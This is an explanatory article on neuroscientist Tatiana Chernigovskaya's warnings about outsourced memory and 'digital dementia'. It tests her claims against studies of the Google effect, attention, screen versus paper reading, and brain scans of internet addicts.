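# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on digital dependence, outsourced memory and "digital dementia"

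## Who Chernigovskaya is and what she warns about

Tatiana Chernigovskaya is a Russian neuroscientist and linguist at St Petersburg University who studies how the brain handles language. She is also well known in Russia as a lecturer and interviewee. For several years she has warned that people who leave remembering, reading and thinking to phones, search engines and AI programs will do all three worse. Her examples are everyday habits, such as listening to a short summary of a novel instead of reading it, or letting ChatGPT do the work. She does not oppose technology as such, and does not believe anyone could stop it.

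### Career, posts and the 2026 book

Chernigovskaya was born in Leningrad (now St Petersburg) in 1947 and came to brain research through the study of speech. She took a degree in English philology at the city's university, specialising in experimental phonetics, the laboratory study of speech sounds, and then moved into physiology. According to a university author biography, СПбГУ's *Черниговская Татьяна Владимировна*, she worked until 1998 at the Sechenov Institute of the Academy of Sciences, in laboratories for bioacoustics, differences between the brain's two hemispheres, and the physiology of the senses. Her first thesis, in 1977, was on how people hear slow fluctuations in the loudness of a sound. She later earned doctorates in both biology and philology, according to a speaker biography, Kazan Federal University's *Tatyana Chernigovskaya*. The Russian "doctor of sciences" is a higher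 degree taken after the equivalent of a PhD.

Sources differ on her current post. St Petersburg University's *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025), an interview published on its website in March 2025, introduces her as Director of its Institute for Cognitive Studies. НИА Нижний Новгород's *«Нам бы надо опомниться»* (2026) ("We ought to come to our senses"), a regional news agency's report on her lecture in August 2026, names her as head of the university's laboratory for cognitive research. She already held the laboratory post when St Petersburg University (2019) announced that she had joined an Academy of Sciences council on the methodology of AI and cognitive research. She may hold both posts, or the agency may have used an old biography.

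Her experiments are mostly about language. According to St Petersburg University's undated staff profile, *Chernigovskaya Tatiana*, she has more than 350 publications. The profile's selection includes brain-scanning studies of regular and irregular Russian verbs, eye-tracking studies of ambiguous sentences, and papers from the 1980s on bilingualism and the brain's hemispheres. It ends in 2017 and includes no experiment on how phones, search engines or AI programs affect memory. In 2025 she named memory, reading and the perception of virtual reality among her research interests, so the subject is not foreign to her. But when she talks about gadgets, she is mostly reporting other people's research or her own observations, and her two doctorates do not settle whether she is right.

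She has written about AI more as a theorist than as an experimenter. In *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе* (Черниговская, 2021), published in a philosophy journal, she discussed the brain, meaning and neural networks. A year later she was one of fourteen contributors to the council's book on people and AI systems, *Человек и системы искусственного интеллекта* (Лекторский, Васильев and colleagues, 2022). The Academy of Sciences gave her a gold medal in 2017 for popularising science. In the 2025 interview she said that nothing she had done in science qualified as a discovery.

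Her latest book is *The Brain and Its "I"* (AST, 2026), which she wrote with the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin. Svetlana Yastrebova reviewed it in *What is my mind?* (2026), published in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The book's first part is a short history of brain research. The second is a set of dialogues in which the two draw up twenty questions that a theory of the brain would have to answer, and end by equating brain and mind. The third collects their television appearances, conference talks and articles. They recorded the dialogues in the Altai mountains several years ago, and the third part also includes earlier material, so a remark in the book may describe the phones and AI programs of some year before 2026.

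### The warnings, by date

Her earliest warnings are the least well documented. *Internet, Brain and Addiction*, a post dated 2021 on the website Excellence Reporter, contains English transcripts of two of her YouTube talks but doesn't give the title, place or date of either. In them she describes a "Google generation" that has never known a world without digital devices. She says these young people lack social skills, and that they sit together in a café looking at their phones and may even be texting one another across the table. She also says that internet addiction physically changes the brain, and urges parents to challenge their children with difficult books, demanding films and serious music so that they do not rely on Google alone for answers.

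These two videos are unidentified and translated, which makes them poor evidence, but the talks are almost certainly hers because they repeat points she makes elsewhere. Their exact wording and dates remain uncertain. In one talk she complains that a player can "kill" fifty people in a game and find them all alive at the next login, that young adults no longer know how to flirt, and that an online "Peter Sidorov" might really be five people. All three points appear, with small changes, in RIA Novosti's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2024), a long interview from September 2024 in which the online stranger is a 72-year-old called Sidor Petrovich. The other talk ends with a plea to remember that humans are more than machines for consuming hamburgers, and in March 2025 she asked whether eating hamburgers was all that would remain for people who delegated their brain work.

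The 2024 interview is a much better source. It names the interviewer, Olga Lipich, and prints her questions along with the answers, and the university published an English translation. Most of the conversation is about consciousness in animals and machines. When Lipich asked what smartphones do to memory, Chernigovskaya first talked about handwriting. She said that giving it up is bad because it changes motor skills and the brain areas behind them, but that nobody can do much about it, just as nobody writes with a quill any more. On memory itself, she repeated the advice of Natalia Bekhtereva, the neurophysiologist after whom the Institute of the Human Brain in St Petersburg is named, to throw away notebooks and memorise all telephone numbers, surnames, patronymics and appointments. Lipich thought this almost unrealistic today and suggested learning poems or music instead. Chernigovskaya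 agreed, saying that "memory needs constant training."

Chernigovskaya was more careful when Lipich asked whether intelligence, especially among the young, was declining now that information had become so easy to get. She replied that everything has its effect and turned to the problem of student papers written by AI, but did not say that intelligence was falling. In the same interview, she insisted on a distinction between information and knowledge. Knowledge, in her account, has structure and links causes to effects, and people need a teacher to build it. Someone with a smartphone can have all the information on the internet and still lack knowledge.

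By March 2025 her attention had moved to AI. She told the university's interviewer that people who hand complex mental work to it can lose their own creative abilities, and referred to "several articles in reputable international journals" without naming one. She also conceded that large-scale research on the question was still limited. Her most recent statement was a lecture called "Cognition: Who or What?", which she gave on 24 August 2026 at a cognitive science conference in Nizhny Novgorod. НИА Нижний Новгород reported that she was especially worried about changes in the memory of children and young people, and that she retold a colleague's story of strong students who could not recall their own slides. She said that with memory "in the pocket", its functions are redistributing themselves, and asked why anyone would learn the multiplication table when a gadget does the sums.

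"Redistribution" is a milder claim than decline, since it allows for the possibility that people might be remembering different things or using the freed effort elsewhere. In the same lecture, she said she knew several people with perfect memories who were not at all clever. So she does not equate a full memory with a good mind, and a test of her warnings has to distinguish between them too.

### What she grants to technology

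Chernigovskaya sees more good in digital technology than her gloomy, quotable remarks suggest. In the second of the two transcribed talks, she called the benefits of digital life undeniable: vast digital libraries, museums anyone can visit from home, online courses, and remote study at leading universities. In 2024 she added that social media help people who are ill or lonely, as they did many people during the pandemic lockdowns, and that some computer games are very good at developing speed of thought and reaction. In 2025 she welcomed AI that examines thousands of X-rays, which no doctor could do.

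She also does not think that prohibition would work. Progress "cannot be stopped", she says in the same talk, and in 2024 she dismissed banning the internet as a game not worth playing. Her practical proposals are modest. Adults can limit the time children spend on gadgets and choose the content, and she mentioned expensive schools that hand out phones only briefly in the evening, for a call to parents and a friend. Above all, she says, adults should explain the dangers. In the first talk she described a scheme in which children earn two hours of gaming by doing well at school, but admitted that she did not know whether it would work.

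### How her words circulate

Russian news sites use Chernigovskaya's quotable remarks as headlines. The Nizhny Novgorod agency published its account of her lecture at 10:55 on 26 August 2026. At 11:16 it published a much shorter item, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Татьяна Черниговская* (2026), with the line about perfect memories as its headline and a link to the longer account. Two weeks later, RuNews24's *«Не общайтесь с придурками»* (2026) centred on her supposed advice not to associate with morons and introduced her as a scientist whose phrases instantly become quotations.

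Retellings of Chernigovskaya's remarks can lose her caveats even when they name their source. Artyom Girik of the magazine *Profile* based a news item on one line from her 2024 interview with RIA Novosti. Its headline was *Нейрофизиолог Черниговская заявила, что домашние животные обладают сознанием* ("Neurophysiologist Chernigovskaya declared that domestic animals possess consciousness"). She did tell the agency that she had no doubts about dolphins, elephants and long-domesticated pets, but the headline omits what she said a few lines later, that she just saw it and could not prove it.

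Other texts cannot be traced to their original source. *Татьяна Черниговская*, an interview, circulates as a document that Oleg Figovsky supplied. It has no date or interviewer's name, and it credits the news agency TASS only with the photograph. In it she discusses immortality, genetics and AI, and the style is recognisably hers, but a reader cannot tell which year's AI she was talking about. Repost sites also carry many one-line quotations under her name with neither date nor occasion. Some may well be genuine, but nobody can check them, so they are no basis for deciding what she thinks. The dated interviews and the lecture report do provide a basis, and the two transcribed talks can be used with some caution.

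### Which labels are hers

Four terms often come up in warnings like these. The "Google effect" is the finding that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. "Clip thinking" (*klipovoe myshlenie*) is a Russian term for taking in information as short, unconnected fragments. "Digital dementia" is a popular label, not a medical diagnosis, for memory and attention problems that people blame on heavy device use. "Cognitive offloading" is psychologists' term for using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task.

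Chernigovskaya uses none of the four labels in the 2024 and 2025 interviews or in the two talks, and none appears in the Nizhny Novgorod agency's account of what she said about memory. The only label she uses is "Google generation", which she presents as a term already in circulation. She lectures often and may have used one of the four elsewhere, but a writer who says she warned of "digital dementia" should be able to cite where she did so.

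Other people do use these words. Нечунаев (2018) drew on the neuropsychiatrists Manfred Spitzer and Theo Compernolle to explain digital dementia in *Преодоление клипового мышления у современных студентов*, which is about overcoming clip thinking in students. On 9 September 2026, sixteen days after Chernigovskaya's lecture, Gennady Onishchenko, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, called for limits on children's access to gadgets. He said that their brains grow lazy and that digital dementia threatens them, according to РИА Новости's *Онищенко призвал ограничить доступ детей к гаджетам* (2026). A reader who saw both stories that month could easily credit her with the phrase.

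### Memory and cognitive offloading

Psychologists usually divide remembering into three stages. In encoding, a person attends to something and the brain registers it as a pattern of activity across many nerve cells. People encode poorly what they barely notice. In storage, the connections between those cells change so that the pattern can return later. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, helps to bind the parts of a memory, which grows more stable over the following hours and days, partly during sleep. In recall, a cue such as a question or a smell reactivates part of the pattern, and the rest follows. Recalling a fact also makes it easier to recall again, which is why students who test themselves tend to remember more than those who only reread.

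Cognitive offloading can take over at any of these stages. Someone who photographs a timetable may never encode it, someone who puts an appointment in a calendar has no need to store it, and someone who searches for a half-remembered name skips the effort of recall. A shopping list is also offloading, and so is the paper notebook that Bekhtereva wanted people to throw away, so the worry that Chernigovskaya passes on is not specific to smartphones.

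A person who relies on a phone for a friend's number may not know the number when the battery dies. That loss is small and specific, and the person may have put the spared effort to good use. Chernigovskaya's advice about constant training is based on the assumption that memory in general weakens in people who stop exercising it, which would be a bigger loss. An experiment showing that people forget the numbers they have saved would not by itself test that assumption.

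## Memory kept in devices: the Google effect

Chernigovskaya's most detailed example of failing memory comes from Alexander Auzan, dean of the economics faculty at Moscow State University, whose observation she retold in her August 2026 lecture. Strong students can prepare a presentation of 72 slides, but when someone asks them about a contradiction between slide 8 and slide 10, they no longer remember what was on those slides. In НИА Нижний Новгород's account, she went on from this story to talk about memory "in the pocket" and the multiplication table.

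### Why noticing a contradiction takes memory

The agency reports the story without an argument, but one is easy to reconstruct. Two slides can contradict each other even if each looks fine alone. To notice the contradiction, a person reading slide 10 has to remember what was on slide 8. The file holds both slides, but a student who remembers nothing of slide 8 has no reason to go back to it. Comparing every slide with every other would be impractical, since 72 slides make 2,556 pairs. So a stored file cannot replace memory for noticing contradictions.

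That is a good argument about noticing a contradiction, but it is weaker about what comes afterwards, because once a teacher has pointed to the two slides, the students can open both and compare them. A colleague or a program might also find the contradiction for them, though the students would need to know the subject to judge whether it was real.

The multiplication table is a less convincing example, because a person can get the product from a calculator without having to notice anything first. Knowing the table still helps a little, since someone who knows it sees at once that 7 × 8 cannot be 65 and that they must have pressed a wrong key.

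Benjamin Storm, a psychologist who has run several of the experiments described below, told his university's news service (UC Santa Cruz, 2018) that people who get used to looking everything up on Google retrieve less from their own memory and lose the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". Psychologists call these structures schemas, organised frameworks into which a person fits new facts. A student with a schema for the whole presentation would be more likely to feel that slide 10 did not belong.

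Chernigovskaya's remark about "very unintelligent" people with perfect memories fits Auzan's story if good thinking needs both memory and something more. According to НИА Нижний Новгород's shorter item, she made the remark while distinguishing thinking from understanding, which she described as compressing a text to what it is ultimately about. A student who had compressed the 72 slides into one line of argument would probably remember what slide 8 was for, even after forgetting its wording. On this reading, Auzan's students lacked understanding at least as much as memory, and Bekhtereva's advice to learn telephone numbers by heart would not have helped them.

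The story is also only an anecdote, and it reached the agency's readers third-hand. It omits how many students Auzan had in mind, whether they had divided the slides among themselves, and how long ago they had made them. Few speakers know their slides by number. Above all, it lacks a comparison with students from before smartphones, who may have forgotten their own long papers just as quickly. Experiments can provide such a comparison, at least for simple facts.

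### The 2011 experiments

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known experiments on the subject in *Google Effects on Memory* (*Science*, 2011). Wegner had long studied what he called transactive memory, which partners share by remembering who or what holds a fact rather than the fact itself. In a couple, one person knows the relatives' birthdays, the other knows when the car insurance runs out, and both know whom to ask. The three psychologists suspected that computers and search engines had become such partners. "We become part of the system and we end up trusting it," Wegner said in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* (2011).

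In the experiment behind the term "Google effect", 60 students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed it would be erased. The researchers also told half of each group to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could, without being able to look at the saved ones. Students who expected the computer to erase their typing recalled more, and the instruction to remember made no reliable difference.

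Another of the four experiments tested transactive memory more directly. The computer told participants which folder it had put each statement in, and they later recalled about half of the folders but less than a quarter of the statements. This second finding is less certain than the first. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023) describes a study that again found better recall for statements people believed erased, regardless of their instructions, but no significant difference between recall of statements and folders.

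Nobody in the 2011 typing experiment used Google or the internet, despite the name "Google effect". The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed this out at the time and added that people might forget just as much after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend. If so, the Google effect is a new name for something people have done since they began keeping notes.

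### The experiment that failed to replicate

The failed replication that popular accounts sometimes cite against the Google effect was of a different experiment from the same paper, one that did not measure memory for facts. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue, while holding a six-digit number in mind. People tend to be slower at this task when the word itself catches their attention. After hard questions, the students were slower with words such as "Google" and "Yahoo" than with "Nike" and "Target". Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

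In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 published experiments. They chose the first study in each paper that reported a significant effect, so they repeated only the colour task from the 2011 paper's four experiments. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum, the original result was 0.37. The repeat, with 234 participants, found 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

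Sparrow and Liu did not answer the replication team's requests for materials, and Wegner had died in 2013. Sparrow objected afterwards that the original students had memorised a new six-digit number for every word, whereas the new participants kept one number in mind throughout. She also said that the computer words, which included the early search engines "Altavista" and "Lycos", were out of date because her team had run the experiment in 2006.

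Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed most of these objections. His team in Berlin chose up-to-date German words, showed each only once, and gave participants a new number every time. After hard questions, the 89 people he analysed took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words. His data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The idea that a hard question automatically brings Google to mind therefore has little support. But neither team tested whether people forget what they have saved, so neither result is evidence against that claim.

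### When people let saved facts go

Other researchers have retested the forgetting itself, with mixed results. One study that sceptics cite, Friede's student thesis *Googling to forget* (2013), did not find the effect, but it had only 20 participants, ten young and ten older. A study that small can easily miss a real effect.

Schooler and Storm (2021) reported a more informative test in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*. Before the typing task, some participants did a practice round in which the computer's saving worked, and others did one in which it failed. The Google effect appeared after the first kind of practice but not after the second. They then repeated the version with reliable saving, using trivia on ten different topics, and found the effect again. People seem to let a fact go when they have reason to trust the device storing it. However, *Digital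 Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, points out that Sparrow's team found the effect without any practice round, so it is unclear why one should have been necessary ten years later.

Three Moscow psychologists, Vzorin, Bukinich and Nurkova (2024), went further and argued that this forgetting is sensible. *Reconsidering the "Google effect"* appeared in the psychology journal of Chernigovskaya's university. In their experiment, 69 people, aged 20 on average, played a detective looking through photographs of clues in a police archive. In notes, an investigator told them whether to remember each clue, and whether to save it, delete it or move on. A week later they learned that the archive had been destroyed, and had to pick the clue they had seen from each set of four similar pictures.

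Players picked deleted clues more often than saved ones, both when they were supposed to remember the clues and when the notes gave no instruction about remembering. For clues the investigator had called useless, saving or deleting made no difference. Vzorin and colleagues conclude that the Google effect depends on what a person expects to need and is not automatic. Their evidence is reasonable but thin. They also write in the abstract that players recognised deleted clues better than skipped ones, but their detailed results show no significant difference. Picking out a familiar picture is also much easier than recalling the content of a slide.

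If people forget selectively, they should remember what matters in their work. Blinnikova and Sapegin (2026), in *Google Effect on Remembering Professionally Specific and Non-Specific Information*, tested this on 100 doctors. Each doctor typed 40 facts, either medical findings or general trivia of the kind Sparrow had used, and learned that the computer would either save or delete them. After five minutes of a number puzzle, the doctors had ten minutes to write down what they remembered.

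| Facts the doctors typed | Average recalled, told "saved" | Average recalled, told "deleted" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 8.64 | 10.90 | 2.26 (significant) |
| Medical findings | 9.62 | 10.68 | 1.06 (not significant) |

Blinnikova and Sapegin suggest that doctors take responsibility for medical knowledge and do not hand it over to a machine. They also noticed that the doctors abbreviated most of the medical facts as they typed but copied the trivia word for word, which suggests that the doctors handled the two kinds of material differently. Still, the study does not establish that the Google effect is weaker for medical facts, because the researchers compared "saved" with "deleted" separately for each kind of material and never tested whether one gap was larger than the other. The gaps differ by 1.2 facts, and the published figures, with 25 doctors in each group, give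 a standard error of about 1.3 for that difference. A larger study might find that doctors also remember saved medical facts less well than deleted ones.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants, reported a moderate average effect. This average can't be used to estimate how much people forget of what they save, because the studies measured very different things. Besides Sparrow's experiments, they include work on reading exams on screen or on paper, phone-based memory training for older people, and people's confidence in their own knowledge. Their results range from a fairly large effect in the opposite direction to a very large one in the expected direction.

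### What saving frees up

Forgetting one thing can make it easier to learn another. Storm and his student Sean Stone showed this in 2015 with lists of words. Participants studied one file, then either saved it or closed it without saving before studying a second. Scientific American reported that those who had saved the first file remembered more of the second. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file held only two words instead of eight, too few to interfere with learning the second. Storm's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, is that saving lets people stop maintaining the old material and concentrate on the new.

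Later studies have replicated this result. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports the benefit for learned movements as well as words. In *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed*, Fellers and Storm (2024) found it even when people saved only part of a single list. They note that writing the words down can produce it too, so the benefit, like the forgetting, may have little to do with computers.

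A student of Auzan's who saves slide 8 and stops trying to remember it may learn slide 10 better, but would need to remember both to compare them. In one case in the 2021 experiments on saving, people also remembered the saved words less well. But those experiments used lists of unrelated words, and none of the experiments described here asked anyone to find a contradiction. The inference from forgotten trivia to poorer reasoning is plausible but untested.

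### A forgotten fact and a weaker memory

In the typing experiments, researchers randomly assigned participants to expect that the computer would either save the facts or delete them, so the two groups had, on average, equally good memories and similar habits with phones and computers. Those who expected deletion recalled more because they thought they would have to manage without the computer. This shows that people did not store certain facts but could remember more when they saw a reason to, which would be unlikely if devices had already destroyed the ability.

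Chernigovskaya's advice about constant training assumes that the ability to remember declines without it, which an experiment lasting an hour or a week cannot test. Researchers would have to measure the same people's memory over years, and ideally assign some of them at random to rely less on their devices. Comparing heavy and light phone users would not be enough, since people with poor memories may rely on their phones more.

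The review *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017) found only limited evidence that mobile devices had tangible effects on memory and knowledge. Gong and Yang mention a randomised trial from 2009 in which older people with no experience of the internet learned to use it. The trial found no effect, good or bad, on their cognitive abilities. This is mildly reassuring about older people, but we can infer little from it about children who have had phones from the start, the group that worries Chernigovskaya most.

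Even a lower score on a memory test would not necessarily mean that the mind had got worse. Vzorin and colleagues recall the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's reply to the claim that children's memory declines as they grow up. Older children lose some of their picture-like memory and learn languages less easily, but Vygotsky saw this as a reorganisation of the mind, much like Chernigovskaya's "redistribution", rather than a defect. This only partly answers her worry, because someone would still have to show what people now do better in exchange.

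The phrase "digital amnesia" makes it easy to confuse a forgotten fact with a failing memory. Like "digital dementia", it applies a medical word to something as ordinary as not learning a number that is in one's phone. The phrase began as marketing. The McGill Office for Science and Society traces it to the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab, which commissioned surveys on whether people used their phones as a form of memory. The company, which sells antivirus software, then warned in its report that 58% of respondents had no such software and only 29% backed up their devices, so most of their "memories" were in danger.

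Researchers have since adopted the phrase. *Digital amnesia*, a paper from August 2026, reports that people remembered works of art much less well after screenshotting them than after just looking at them. The finding may matter to anyone who screenshots lecture slides instead of studying them, but it concerns memory for particular pictures and does not show that anyone's memory had weakened in general.

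### Plato on writing

The worry is far older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing will weaken memory, because people will stop exercising it and rely on marks outside themselves. He adds that by reading a great deal without a teacher, they will seem wise without being so. Chernigovskaya draws a very similar distinction between information and knowledge.

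The usual reply is that people know of this complaint only because Plato wrote it down. The king may have been right about memory, since few people today can recite a long epic by heart. But writing let people keep and build on far more knowledge than any one person could remember. It also helps people find contradictions, which Auzan's students could not do. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in the 1970s that writing made this easier because a reader can lay two statements side by side, while a listener has to rely on memory for the earlier one.

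This reply answers the claim that storing knowledge outside the head must make people more foolish, but it does not prove that phones will turn out as well as writing did. Readers and writers usually had to take in a text to use it, whereas a student today can save a file without reading it. Putting two slides side by side helps only someone who reads both.

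## Attention, deep reading and the claim of brain damage

Many Russian teachers complain that their students can't keep reading long enough to compare two slides, a problem popularly called "clip thinking". Chernigovskaya has said less about attention than about memory. She comes closest to the subject when she complains about people who listen to a short summary of a novel instead of reading it. Russian readers will probably take that as a remark about clip thinking, which many of them consider an established fact.

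### From Toffler's "blips" to clip thinking

The American futurist Alvin Toffler wrote in *The Third Wave* (1980) that people lived in a "blip culture", bombarded with disconnected scraps of news, advertising and imagery. A blip is a spot of light on a radar screen. The Russian translation turned "blips" into "clips", and the parenting site ГМД-медиа gives "clip culture" as Toffler's original English term. To a Russian reader a *klip* is a music video, so the idea sounds like a complaint about MTV, which did not exist when Toffler wrote. Toffler was also fairly hopeful, and expected people to learn to put the blips together for themselves.

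Fyodor Girenok, a philosopher at Moscow State University, usually gets credit for the term "clip thinking". Natalia Nebogatova, in Лайфхакер's *Что такое клиповое мышление* (2025) ("What is clip thinking"), connects it with an article he published in 2014. The term must be older, since the cultural theorist Konstantin Frumkin listed the causes of clip thinking in 2010. He blamed the faster pace of life, the demand for fresher and more varied information, the habit of doing several things at once, and the growth of dialogue throughout society.

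Girenok used the word "clip" for a way of thinking he considered Russian, in which a person grasps a matter at once through an image instead of linking one judgement to the next. Mitrofanova (2019), in *Клиповое мышление*, quotes him as saying that European culture rests on proof, whereas Russian culture, with its Byzantine roots, rests on showing. Teachers and journalists then applied the word to teenagers with phones. They describe a clip thinker as someone who decides quickly, switches easily between subjects and remembers pictures well, but struggles to concentrate for long or to follow causes and effects.

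Nebogatova says that nobody has done research with measurable data on clip thinking, which is slightly too strong, because Mitrofanova did give people a test for it. Mitrofanova concluded that the young prefer video to books and newspapers, and that most of them get tired during mental work. But a preference for video is not a way of thinking, and mental fatigue existed long before phones. To show that clip thinking is a distinct type, a researcher would have to separate it from poor concentration, a small vocabulary and boredom with the text, and then find the same pattern in the same people across different subjects. Nebogatova found no evidence of that kind.

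Oksana Turkina, a health-science specialist interviewed by ГМД-медиа, thinks that people who talk about clip thinking are really talking about attention. The site belongs to the makers of an app for tracking children, so it is a weak authority, but her distinction between thinking and attention is sensible, since a person can reason well about a subject for three minutes before getting distracted, or stare at a page for an hour without understanding any of it.

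Russian researchers have found something close to the second case. When people skim a web page, their eyes often trace an F, moving across the top lines and then down the left-hand side. Borisenko, Ganicheva and colleagues (2025) told teenagers to read an educational hypertext, a text with links between its parts, analytically, and tracked their eyes as they read. Instead of skimming in an F, the teenagers went through nearly all of the text, which eye-tracking researchers call the commitment pattern, but most still understood little. So these teenagers could stop skimming when asked, and skimming can't explain why they understood so little.

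### Evidence on attention

Attention is easier to test than clip thinking, and the worry about it has better support. Alexander Maksimenko, a professor at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, cited some of the evidence in Kommersant's *Мозг на аутсорсинге* (2026) ("The outsourced brain"). Douglas Parry, he said, had found that the mere presence of a smartphone reduces working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Maksimenko described this as a redistribution of resources, which is close to Chernigovskaya's word for what happens to memory.

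He also cited an experiment by Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025), *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. They asked 467 adults to block the internet on their phones for two weeks but keep calls and text messages. The participants' ability to keep their attention on a dull task improved by about as much as it typically declines in ten years of ageing. If two weeks without mobile internet can restore some attention, the phone had not destroyed it. The exact size of the gain is doubtful, though, because many participants did not keep the block on for the whole period and all of them knew what the experiment was about.

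Distraction also has an immediate effect on learning. *Understanding the Influence of Digital Technology on Human Cognitive Processes* (Barros, 2024) describes an experiment in which two groups of students heard the same lecture, one with laptops open and one with them closed. The students with open laptops did worse in a test straight afterwards because they had missed parts of the lecture. This is a good reason to close laptops during lectures, but it is little evidence of how well the students could pay attention the next day.

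The most worrying evidence of lasting change in children comes from a Swedish-led study, *Digital Media, Genetics, and Risk for ADHD Symptoms in Children* (Samson Nivins and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 8,000 American children for four years from the age of nine or ten. It found that children who used more social media became slightly more inattentive over time, and it found no such association for television or video games. Children who were inattentive to begin with did not go on to use more social media, which makes it less likely that inattention led to the social media use. The effect was small for any one child, and something else in the children's lives may still explain it. Even so, the study comes much closer to testing Chernigovskaya's worry than anything published about clip thinking.

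### Difficult books, on paper and on screen

In one of the two talks that Excellence Reporter posted under the date 2021, Chernigovskaya advises giving children difficult books, films and music because "their neural networks need to be challenged and strengthened". She adds that comic books will not do. Her advice is close to what reading researchers call "deep reading", which is slow, sustained reading in which the reader infers, connects and judges.

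She is right that reading changes the brain. As Barros notes, people who learn to read develop a region specialised in recognising written words. It is harder to show that difficult books do more for a child than easy ones, or that the benefit spreads to thinking in general. *Early-initiated childhood reading for pleasure* (Yun-Jun Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that, among over 10,000 young American adolescents, those who had read for pleasure from an early age did better in cognitive tests. However, children who find reading easy are also more likely to enjoy it, and the study did not randomly assign children to read for pleasure.

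Researchers have tested music more rigorously, at least in children who learn to play it. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2020) pooled 54 studies in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*. Music lessons seemed to improve general mental abilities a little, but the benefit vanished in the studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group some other activity. If learning an instrument doesn't strengthen thinking in general, listening to serious music is unlikely to.

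Most experiments on reading and technology test something different, whether people understand the same text less well on a screen than on paper. Pablo Delgado and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Don't throw away your printed books*, a meta-analysis of 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants. Comprehension was 0.21 standard deviations higher on paper, which means that a randomly chosen paper reader would do better than a randomly chosen person reading on a screen about 56% of the time. The gap was wider when readers were short of time, and it grew between 2000 and 2017, although one might have expected it to shrink as people got used to screens.

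Virginia Clinton (2019) found much the same in *Reading from paper compared to screens*, which pooled 33 studies.

| What Clinton compared | Paper's advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All texts | 0.25 |
| Informational texts | 0.32 |
| Stories | 0.04 |

People reading on screens were also worse at judging how well they had understood the text. This may partly explain their lower comprehension, since people who think they have understood a page have no reason to reread it. For stories, the difference in comprehension between screen and paper was practically zero. Chernigovskaya's advice concerns the difficulty of the book, so a child who reads *War and Peace* on a tablet is following it, and she herself praises digital libraries. However, most texts in these experiments were far shorter than a novel, and a tablet with notifications switched on is a worse place to read one.

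The paper advantage may not apply to texts written for the screen. In *Adolescents' Understanding of Electronic Educational Hypertext (in Comparison with Printed Hypertext)* (2024), Russian teenagers did better with hypertext on a screen than with a printed version, but only 9.7% could correctly and fully state the main idea, and 50.5% failed the task. If understanding is compression, as Chernigovskaya says, most of these students did not understand what they had read, in either format. The study did not compare them with an earlier generation, so it cannot show whether phones are to blame. In September, Tatar-inform (2026) reported on research claiming that younger schoolchildren have become faster at processing information but less deep and systematic in their thinking. To support this claim, researchers would need results on the same tests from children tested in earlier years.

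The experiments also leave open whether years of screen reading make people worse readers, because each participant reads one text and answers questions about it, usually within the hour. Lidia Altamura and colleagues (2023) came closer to an answer in *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off?*, a meta-analysis of reading habits covering almost 470,000 participants. How much people read on screens in their free time was barely related to how well they understood texts (the correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). More digital reading went with slightly worse comprehension among younger pupils and slightly better comprehension among older students. Perhaps chats and posts crowd out books at the age when children most need the practice, or perhaps weak young readers prefer chats and posts.

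### Addicts' brains and heavy users' brains

Chernigovskaya makes her most alarming claim in the same two talks. In one, she says that internet addiction alters the brain's grey matter (largely the bodies of nerve cells) and white matter (largely the fibres that connect them). In the other, she says that people who spend excessive time in virtual environments show "the same structural changes as those of drug addicts and alcoholics", and that long immersion can cause both kinds of tissue to deteriorate.

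She names no study, but two Chinese ones fit her description well. Hao Lei's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences scanned 35 people aged 14 to 21, 17 of whom the researchers had classed from interviews as having internet addiction disorder. The scans measured how water moves through white matter. In healthy white matter it moves mostly along the fibres, and in the addicted group its movement was less orderly. TechNewsWorld reported, almost in Chernigovskaya's words, that the changes were similar to those in people hooked on drugs or alcohol. A BBC story relayed by Armenpress, Armenia's state news agency, as *Web addicts "have brain changes"* made the same comparison and called the research preliminary.

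The claim about grey matter probably comes from a June 2011 study that Scientific American's *High Wired* covered. Kai Yuan and colleagues compared 18 students who said they were addicted, mainly to online multiplayer games, with 18 who were not. The first group had less grey matter in several regions, and the difference was greater in those who had been addicted longer.

Neither team scanned any drug addicts or alcoholics. The researchers noticed a resemblance to published findings about such people, which is a much weaker claim than "the same structural changes". Chernigovskaya also replaces internet addiction with "excessive time". The young people in these studies had lost control of their internet use, and some of the gamers played for most of the day. Neither study included a group of merely heavy users, such as teenagers who spend four hours a day on a phone.

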